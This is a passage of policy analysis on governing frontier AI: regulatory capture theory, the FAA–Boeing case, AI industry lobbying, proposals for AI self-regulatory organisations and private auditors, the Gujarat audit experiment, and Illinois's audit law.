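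The result also depends on what happens when the laboratory misses its deadline. Suppose it did so in ten of the 100 cases, with the same mix of dangerous and safe models as in the rest. Letting the emergency orders lapse automatically would release two dangerous models and eight safe ones. Renewing them automatically would keep all ten models blocked and leave the agency little reason to hurry the laboratory.

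A 14-day limit on an emergency order suits a model that runs on the developer's servers, because the agency can block the model again if new evidence appears. Nobody can recall published weights, so an order against publishing them has to come before the release. A 30-day limit is easier to justify for that kind of order, because a release that followed a mistaken lapse could not be undone.

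## Regulatory capture and the defences against it

Hearings and courts do little about an agency that is too lenient with developers. Regulatory capture is one possible cause of this leniency.

### Theories of capture

The best-known theory of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire their own regulation, and that governments design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. Cash subsidies attract new companies that share the money, so established firms often prefer rules that keep rivals out. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since 1938.

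Voters put up with this because a few people share the gains while the costs are spread across everyone. Limits on oil imports cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 each. Few people would spend $25 worth of time learning about oil policy, let alone fighting it, but a refiner could gain millions from the limits. Small groups also find it easier to organise, a point Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021).

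Stigler's evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, states where railways made short hauls, and so competed most with trucks, set tighter weight limits on trucks. Texas let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more. But Stigler also tried to explain when states began to license occupations such as barbering and dentistry, and more than half of those estimates were not statistically significant.

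An industry can also steer a regulator by controlling what the regulator knows. In 2010 the law professor Wendy Wagner called this "information capture". Companies send an agency so much technical material that hardly anyone else has the resources to take part. Wagner and two colleagues later examined 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution and found that, before the agency published its proposals, industry had contacted it about 170 times as often as public interest groups had. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is especially likely in fast-changing industries dominated by a few rich companies, because legislators who know they lack expertise turn to those companies for it.

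Regulators may also come to share the industry's outlook without being offered anything in return. The law professor James Kwak called this "cultural capture" in a 2014 study of financial regulation. He suggested that officials are more easily persuaded by people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people they meet often. Cultural capture is hard to prove, since an official who agrees with bankers may do so because their arguments are good.

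### A test for capture

Accusations of capture are much more common than proof. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as a result or process in which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They want anyone who alleges it to do three things:

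1. say what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence or argument could refute;
2. show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest;
3. show that the industry intended this, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Showing that an industry gained from a rule does not prove regulatory capture, because almost any rule helps some companies more than others. A damning quotation does not prove it either. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the federal railway commission, predicting that the commission would increasingly take the railways' view. Scholars have often cited the letter as evidence of capture, but it does not show that the prediction came true.

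Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new regulator. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation worse, but the regulation still does more good than harm. Stigler's followers often treated any capture as a reason to deregulate. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter write that compelling evidence no longer supports the most extreme diagnoses.

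The test has two difficulties. It requires intent, so it excludes most cultural capture, except where the industry cultivated officials on purpose. It also requires a definition of the public interest. Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, suggests looking to the laws Congress has passed. But Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, and a statute is a poor standard when the complaint is that the industry shaped it.

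A policy that a company wants can look like capture even when people with no stake in the company also support it, as with OpenAI's request for more CAISI funding. A weak agency can also look captured. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late. Under that framework, an understaffed CAISI would let dangerous models through even if every official distrusted the industry. If the agency became stricter after it hired more testers, the problem was probably weakness rather than capture.

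Lobbying often gives legislators information they need. It amounts to capture only if it repeatedly moves policy away from the public interest.

### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation two decades before the agency certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, flight control software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

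American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees. Since 2009 Boeing had selected and managed these employees itself. About 1,500 of them worked on its aircraft, supervised by an FAA office of about 45 staff. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

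A committee of the House of Representatives published the most detailed inquiry in September 2020. It found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests knew of this, but none told the FAA. In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful and, on the same day, asked the FAA to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed without knowing of the change.

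The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers in two other disputes, over the MAX's rudder cable protection and another Boeing plane's lightning protection. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the delegated employees who responded reported undue pressure.

Other official inquiries weighed the FAA's faults differently. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that FAA staff had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary found in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures and that the delegation system was sound.

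Carpenter and Moss's test gives a mixed result. The public interest is clear enough, since the law requires the FAA to put safety first. Boeing and its trade association had lobbied for a law, signed three weeks before the first crash, that pushed the FAA to delegate more. The two decisions against the FAA's engineers are the best evidence of capture, because Boeing sought them and the agency's own experts thought them unsafe.

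The FAA's failure to catch MCAS looks different. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements. The FAA was not captured in a decision where Boeing deceived it, although a better-staffed agency might have discovered the truth. The failure as a whole involved weak capture at most, combined with understaffing and deception. Travellers were still safer with FAA certification than without it.

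Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each delegated employee and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with those employees' work. The FAA's acting head had told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own testers would face the same trade-off from the start.

### How AI companies influence policy

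In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no rules, weak rules or rules with the wrong priorities, whereas Stigler had worried about rules that shut out rivals. The study did not measure how much policy changed.

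OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. The year before, OpenAI spent $1.8 million and Anthropic spent $0.7 million. Campaign contributions are much larger. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who oppose strict state AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour stronger rules.

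AI companies do not all want the same regulation, and some have changed their minds. Constantin (2026) writes in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation were complaining by June that his improvised restrictions were worse than anything President Biden had proposed. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It predicts that other groups threatened by AI, such as lawyers, teachers and media companies, will also put pressure on a regulator.

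Staff move in both directions between AI developers and the government bodies that evaluate their models. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the institute that became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neither move is evidence of a lenient decision, and Irving's experience is useful to the institute. A stronger reason for concern is that both bodies still depend on developers for voluntary access to unreleased models.

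### Amodei, Sacks and the charge of capture

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for binding rules. It proposed risk assessments, outside audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of frontier development. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the auditors could be a federal agency or private bodies licensed by the government. The government could also block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities.

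David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that companies making small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). A compliance cost of $10 million a year, for example, would be 0.05 per cent of revenue for a developer with sales of $20 billion, but 20 per cent for one with sales of $50 million.

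The economist Sam Peltzman has made a similar point about rules that do improve safety. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples, the testing of new drugs and the bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, both of which large firms could afford more easily. Stigler also found that regulation can favour small firms, because they have more influence in politics than in the market. For example, the government gave the smallest oil refiners import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they used, and the largest 3.8 per cent.

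Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that the company was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. Sacks, a venture capitalist, also has interests, and he kept some technology investments under an ethics waiver while he was AI czar. He would prefer to rely on product liability to discipline companies, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). That would also be cheaper for many AI investors than an approval system.

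An earlier draft bill is better evidence of what Anthropic wanted from Congress. Politico published the draft in October, after Anthropic had been circulating it on Capitol Hill. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have blocked a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Developers could have paid their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

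Anthropic's draft AI bill would have let evaluators certify themselves, barred the department from ever setting standards for them, and displaced state laws on frontier AI. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, though better on company security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubts that passing it would have been better than passing nothing.

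Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that Anthropic's draft bill left out some of what it hoped to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state laws.

If the draft was an attempt at capture, it was the kind that Wei's experts feared, which leaves the rules too weak, and not the kind that Sacks alleges. But Congress had enacted neither the draft nor Amodei's later plan by early December. No policy had moved, so the charge fails the second part of Carpenter and Moss's test. What remains is a dispute about intent and likely effects, and several kinds of evidence could help to settle it:

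- **Who has to comply.** Sacks's objection would lose most of its force if the law covered only companies with, say, more than $500 million in revenue. It would be strong if Anthropic lobbied to include small developers that pose little risk. The difficult cases are small models that anyone can download and alter, which safety advocates also consider dangerous.
- **What Anthropic asks for in private.** Draft bills and meeting records would show whether it supports the essay's licensed auditors and blocking power when legislators write the text.
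- **What it accepts at its own expense.** Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. That costs money, but OpenAI says it has taken a similar step, and either company can change its mind. Support for a law that let an agency block Anthropic's own models would be more convincing.
- **What happens after a law passes.** If start-ups disappeared while the rules prevented little harm, Sacks would look right. If only start-ups suffered but serious incidents also fell, the rules might still be worth having.

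The evidence so far supports Sacks's claim that fixed costs favour large companies, but not his claim of regulatory capture. It also gives legislators good reason to write their own text.

### Defences and their costs

**Cooling-off periods** make departing officials wait before working or lobbying for companies they regulated. This makes it harder for a company to reward a favour with a job. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission and found that the prospect of private jobs was generally associated with tougher enforcement, probably because the lawyers wanted to show their skill.

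A developer might hire the tester who found the most flaws in its models. The risk of favours is greater among officials who decide on releases, so they should face the longest bans on working for developers after they leave office. A two-year ban on every tester would drive away people whose knowledge goes out of date in months.

**Higher pay** makes a future industry job less tempting and helps an agency recruit. The UK institute has advertised research posts at up to £145,000, which is high for the civil service but far below what frontier developers pay. Since 1989, American bank regulators have been able to pay more than most other agencies, and they still missed much of what led to the 2008 crisis. Higher pay probably helps agencies gain expertise more than it prevents capture.

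**Levies** replace fees that a company pays to a regulator it has chosen. Before 2008, American savings banks could pick their regulator by changing their charters. Washington Mutual supplied more than a tenth of the income of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which treated the bank gently until the bank failed in September 2008. A compulsory levy on all frontier developers would prevent them from choosing which regulator to fund. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, several changes, including paying auditors from a central pool, made their pollution reports more accurate.

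Companies that help to set the terms of a levy gain another way to bargain. American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992 in return for review deadlines. Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Legislators should therefore set an AI levy without tying it to faster reviews.

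**Contact registers** list officials' meetings with companies. They can reveal one-sided access, or a difference between a company's public and private requests. In 2023 TIME used a records request to obtain documents showing that OpenAI had asked the EU to soften parts of the AI Act while its chief executive was publicly calling for regulation. A register that included companies' written proposals would have made this public sooner. There is little evidence that registers alone change decisions, but they are easy to justify because they don't deprive regulators of expertise.

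**Rotation** stops inspectors from spending years with the same company. The best evidence comes from American banks that state and federal examiners take turns inspecting. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) found that federal examiners downgraded the banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners did. These banks rotate between agencies rather than individual inspectors, but the finding shows how much the result can depend on who inspects. With only about five frontier developers, inspectors would soon return to the same companies, and they would need months after each move to learn how another developer's systems work. Rotating each team's leader while keeping its specialists would lose less knowledge.

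**A funded public advocate** addresses the problem that Stigler described, because one office acts for millions of people who each have little at stake. Many American states pay for such an office to represent consumers when electricity companies ask to raise prices. Stephen Littlechild (2009) found that settlements involving Florida's advocate accounted for most of the value of price reductions there. A public advocate in AI regulation could challenge a lenient test or a weak standard. Its job would be harder than an electricity advocate's, because nobody can measure the benefit of a safer model in dollars, as they can with a cut in electricity prices.

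### Tripartism

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed tripartism, in which a public interest group has a formal part in enforcement. The group would see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with the company, and have the same power to sue or prosecute as the regulator. Seats on a governing board would give civil society groups votes, but not necessarily any of these powers.

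The argument starts from a simple game in which a developer can comply with a safety rule or evade it, and the agency can be flexible or strict. The table gives invented scores for each outcome, with the developer's first.

| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Developer evades | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the developer and the agency meet only once, the developer does better by evading and the agency does better by being strict, whatever the other does. Each ends up with a payoff of 1. If they meet repeatedly, the agency can stay flexible while the developer complies and become strict when it doesn't. Each can then get a payoff of 3 every time they meet.

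That cooperation depends on familiarity and trust, which also make capture easier. Suppose the developer evades the rule and hints at a future job for the official in charge. Providing the job lowers the developer's payoff by 1 point and raises the official's by 2. If the official stays flexible, the developer gets 5 − 1 = 4, more than it would get by complying, and the official gets 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 from being strict.

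The model can also include a group with the power to prosecute. If the group catches the developer, the developer gets the 1 point for evading a strict agency minus the cost of the job, which leaves 0. If the chance of being caught is p, evasion brings 4(1 − p) on average. Complying brings 3, so it is the better choice once p exceeds one in four. The group can therefore protect the public even if it misses most violations.

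The developer could try to win over the group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite would let rival groups compete for its place, so that the developer would have to keep winning over new ones. A group could also be too strict, and prosecute a developer over trivial faults to please its donors. The agency then could not guarantee that a sensible compromise it had agreed to would hold.

American workplace safety law has a partial form of tripartism, since it lets workers' representatives accompany inspectors. David Weil (1991) found that unionised workplaces were inspected more often and for longer, and received higher penalties. The theory predicts this difference, although part of it may arise because unions are more common in dangerous work.

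Copying this for AI would mean showing unreleased models and secret test results to another group, which could leak them. A law could limit access to a few people with security clearances and let the group go to court only when the agency had ignored a written warning. The group would also need engineers who can read test logs, and it would have to compete with the developers and the agency to hire them.

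## Private auditors and self-regulatory organisations

Many American proposals of 2026 give private bodies a large part in overseeing AI, partly because these bodies can usually pay engineers more than government agencies can. Private bodies are also harder for a president to control. Their main weakness is that the companies they inspect often choose and pay them.

### What each body can compel

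In the earlier example, a developer must add safeguards to any model that completes at least 50 of 100 simulated cyberattacks. Private bodies could have very different powers over such a rule.

| Body | Its part in the rule | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-setter | Writes the tasks and suggests the limit | Nothing, until a law or contract adopts its standard |
| Auditor | Reports whether the developer followed the rule | Nothing beyond the access that a contract or law gives it |
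| Licensed verifier | Certifies the model under a government licence | No fines, but refusing a certificate can cost the developer a legal benefit or the right to sell |
| Self-regulatory organisation (SRO) | Writes the rule, inspects its members and punishes them | Records, fines and expulsion, under a public agency's supervision |

The model for most of the AI proposals is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an SRO that oversees more than 3,000 American securities brokerages. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to join, and members' fees pay for most of its work. To adopt a new rule, FINRA sends a draft to its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which normally invites public comment and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules, but rarely does. FINRA's staff inspect the brokerages and bring charges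 before a FINRA panel. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Critics think FINRA is too lenient. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, as saying that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay the occasional fine than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG, a consultancy that advises securities litigation firms, counted at least 13 that qualified. SLCG's clients may profit from a harsher view of brokers, which could affect its count of 13 but not the fact that FINRA labelled none.

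### The 2026 proposals

Thomas proposed a self-regulatory organisation for AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the idea in a policy paper in June. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a separate plan, described in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Developers would fund a standards body and at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. If the tests worked well, any frontier model sold in the United States, including those from abroad, would have to pass them. Independent experts would hold most of the board's seats. The body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry.

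Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a similar plan, with the SEC as supervisor. By September, according to Gadinis, the Treasury's version had the body reporting to a Treasury official. Even David Sacks saw merit in Hassabis's idea. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted a clear path from voluntary to mandatory rules, and independent audits to check whether companies complied.

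Thomas's design is the most detailed. The board would have two or three more independent governors than industry governors. Developers would elect the industry governors together, so that no company owned a seat. A candidate for an independent seat would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The supervising agency could veto a new governor but not pick one.

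Dual approval should keep out both industry loyalists and political appointees, but it can also keep out critics. On a board with seven independents and five industry governors, three industry votes would be enough to reject a candidate. Because there would be no sitting independents to approve the first ones, Congress would have to name them or set up a committee to choose them.

The money would come from a levy on companies that sell computing power, within limits set by law. These companies would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer could threaten the budget. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, so CAISI's whole budget would cover only ten. If American spending on AI computing were $300 billion a year, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $300 million, enough for 200 engineers and $100 million of testing.

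The supervisor would have to approve every rule. It could also demand a rule by a deadline, and write its own if the SRO's answer was inadequate. Thomas expects an SRO without this threat to write only the minimum the law requires. On enforcement, Thomas relies partly on rivalry, because each developer wants its competitors inspected. This argument is less convincing for an industry this small, since half a dozen companies can easily agree to enforce the rules leniently against one another. FINRA can expel a small brokerage without noticeably affecting the market, but expelling one of these companies would cut off products that millions of people use.

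### Independence outside the government

*How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) argues that private bodies can supply some of the independence that federal agencies have lost. A president can dismiss an agency's head overnight, whereas a private auditor with a long contract or licence would face political pressure less often, mainly at renewal. A law could also require a formal process for ending the contract early.

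Private testers could also help outsiders judge the government's claims. In the dispute over Fable, the public had to choose between the government's undisclosed evidence and Anthropic's self-interested reply. Wilf-Townsend adds that a president may want to protect a favoured developer, so people who want stricter enforcement also have reason to support this insulation. But he considers complete independence neither possible nor desirable, and warns of "safetywashing", in which an ineffective auditor's approval makes a developer look safer than it is.

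Freedman, in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, proposes a sharper division in which accredited private testers would measure what models can do, and elected and accountable institutions would decide what to do about it. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such testers, and Connecticut has created a pilot programme for them. The idea resembles the "regulatory markets" of Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their scheme, the government sets goals and licenses private regulators, and each developer must hire one.

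Competition among private regulators might produce better tests, but a developer that can choose its regulator may prefer a lenient one. The government could withdraw the licence of a regulator that missed its goals. But if the goal is to prevent a rare catastrophe, the government would learn that the regulator had failed only after the catastrophe happened.

Private measurements also do not bind anyone. A neutral laboratory could have tried the reported Fable jailbreak on weaker models and published the results within days, but the Commerce Department would not have had to wait for the results or accept them. They would have better informed the public and Congress, which is a real benefit but much less than the protection that agency heads used to have.

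### The constitutional limit

An SRO that could block a model would have to satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine. Under this doctrine, binding rules are government power, which Congress must leave with public officials, so a private body may help to regulate others only if an agency has the final word. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which private boards proposed prices and a public commission decided.

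The doctrine still affects how Congress designs these bodies. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law empowering a private horseracing regulator because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the regulator's rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks, but lawsuits over the regulator's enforcement powers continued.

The leading case on FINRA is *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*. FINRA tried to expel Alpine, a Utah brokerage, through an expedited process. Alpine argued that FINRA was either a private body with too much power or a government body with improperly appointed officers. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit accepted part of the first argument. As Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* explains, FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the time to request review had run out, but the rest of the proceeding could go ahead.

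According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the court treated expulsion differently from other sanctions because an expelled brokerage has to close at once, and a later victory at the SEC cannot undo that. The ruling was a preliminary one on what Alpine was likely to prove, and the court did not decide the argument about appointments.

Blocking an AI model falls between a fine and an expulsion in severity. The developer stays in business and may release the model later, but a few months' delay can destroy much of the model's value. An AI SRO would therefore probably need quick agency review of any block. The undecided argument that an SRO should be treated as part of the government is a bigger threat to Thomas's design. If courts accepted it, the SRO's governors could not choose their own successors and would probably lose their protection from removal too.

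### Too much government or too little

The Cato Institute argues that public control of a private regulator tends to grow, citing the history of US securities regulation. The 1934 securities law let stock exchanges largely govern themselves. William Douglas, the SEC's chairman in the late 1930s, wanted the government to hold its power in reserve, like a shotgun "behind the door". Congress extended self-regulation to brokers outside the exchanges, which led to the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much wider power to review and change private rules. Cato argues that a private AI regulator would use public power without answering for it if supervision were loose, but would acquire the approvals, appeals and delays it was supposed to avoid if supervision were tight.

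Cato accepts that some of the tightening was justified, and a later scandal supports this. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many large Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The dealers' association had not stopped the practice. In 1996 the SEC censured the association, which agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement.

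Growing public control weakens the hope that a self-regulatory organisation will be independent, because officials under the president can use each new supervisory power. It is not a strong reason to start with a government agency instead, since FINRA still hires its own staff and does most of the inspections.

Advocacy groups have the opposite worry. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders in September, asking them to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards and to make independent audits mandatory. These requests are compatible with private testers but not with an industry body that writes the rules. Thomas's design would probably not satisfy the groups because the SRO would normally draft the rules, even though a supervisor would approve each one.

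Cato's own plan would divide the work among several private bodies, each under an existing agency. A cybersecurity body might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and a biology body to the health department. CAISI would set the threshold for a frontier model and a minimum standard for all the tests. A public agency would either impose fines, suspensions and bans itself or promptly review them before they took effect.

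Dividing review among several specialised bodies would bring in experts and limit the damage if one body failed. It suits a model built for a single use, such as drug design. General-purpose models would need approval from every body, which would increase the chance of a wrongful rejection. If three bodies each wrongly failed a safe model 5 per cent of the time, and their errors were unrelated, about 14 per cent of safe models would fail at least one review. Some dangers, such as a model that deceives its developer, do not clearly fall to any agency. Cato acknowledges that developers might shop for the most lenient body and that standards could slip. A common minimum standard would help only if somebody checked that each body applied it.

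### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to organise private audits comes from pollution audits of factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year and reports their emissions to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system with the regulator's help.

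The old system had safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for false reports. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and the regulator barely read the reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the measurements cost, so some auditors presumably did not take them all.

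The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and ran for two years. In each region a random half of the plants entered a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Independent technicians made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
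4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate these "back-checks" showed them to be.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Many auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from choosing more honest people.

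The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with those of the other plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Truthful reports may therefore have reduced pollution only because the regulator was willing to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Other evidence in their data suggests that paying for accuracy had its own effect. A central pool without back-checks might achieve much less.

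AI is harder to audit than pollution. A technician can repeat a chemical measurement within weeks, but building AI tests that measure what assessors intend remains "notoriously difficult", according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). A back-check would catch a careless or dishonest tester, but not a bad test that both testers used. There are also far fewer qualified AI evaluators to choose from at random. The conflict of interest, however, is the same.

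### Ratings, audits and accounting standards

Finance has tried several remedies for the same conflict, which arises because bond issuers usually choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds. John Griffin and Dragon Tang found in 2011 that one agency's surveillance staff judged complex debt securities more accurately than colleagues on the business side, and that the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. In 2010 the Senate voted for a public board that would assign agencies to rate such securities, much as in Gujarat. The final law only ordered a study of the idea, which the SEC never adopted.

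Congress went further in regulating company auditors after the energy company Enron, which had hidden debts, collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for the company. A 2002 law restricted such other work and moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to its independent directors, though companies still pay their own auditors. The law also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private nonprofit that inspects auditors and can fine or ban them.

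Inspection seems to improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Those the board could inspect were more willing to warn that a client might fail than those whose governments kept inspectors out. Still, in 2023 the board found significant deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed, though it deliberately picks many risky ones. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, a large accounting firm, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. The firm later paid a $50 million penalty.

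The oversight board also shows that a private body is not necessarily independent of politics. The SEC appoints its members, and in 2010 the Supreme Court treated the board as part of the government and let the SEC dismiss members at will. In 2025 the board's head resigned at the request of the SEC's new chairman.

Gadinis prefers the example of the board that writes international accounting standards. The accounting profession founded its predecessor in 1973, and for decades it worked like a club. The SEC would not recognise its standards until it reformed. In 2001 its members became full-time, gave up their jobs at accounting firms and began to draw salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 public regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, have had a veto over appointments. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

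This is the closest precedent for Thomas's veto without a power to choose. It shows that a regulator can reform a private body by withholding recognition. But the board, though independent of the industry, was not fully independent of governments. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, it gave in to EU pressure and let banks avoid recording some losses, skipping its usual consultation to act quickly.

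### Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from January 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

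The audit mainly covers whether the developer has published a safety framework and followed it. Because the developer writes the framework, it could set weak limits and pass easily. The developer may also stop the auditor from copying documents or taking notes, which protects secrets but would make the audit hard to repeat. The audit provisions do not assign anyone to accredit auditors or check their work. They require "generally accepted auditing standards", which do not yet exist for AI safety. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) concludes that the profession described in the law does not exist.

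Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made a looser promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. Each agreed to have internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The accord creates no legal duty. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

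On 3 December the companies agreed with the White House task force to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They also promised minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan points out.

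| System | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor | Who can dismiss the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, barely | The plant |
| Gujarat, new system | Random draw | Central pool | Independent technicians | Not the plant |
| US company accounts | Independent directors | The company | Oversight board | Independent directors |
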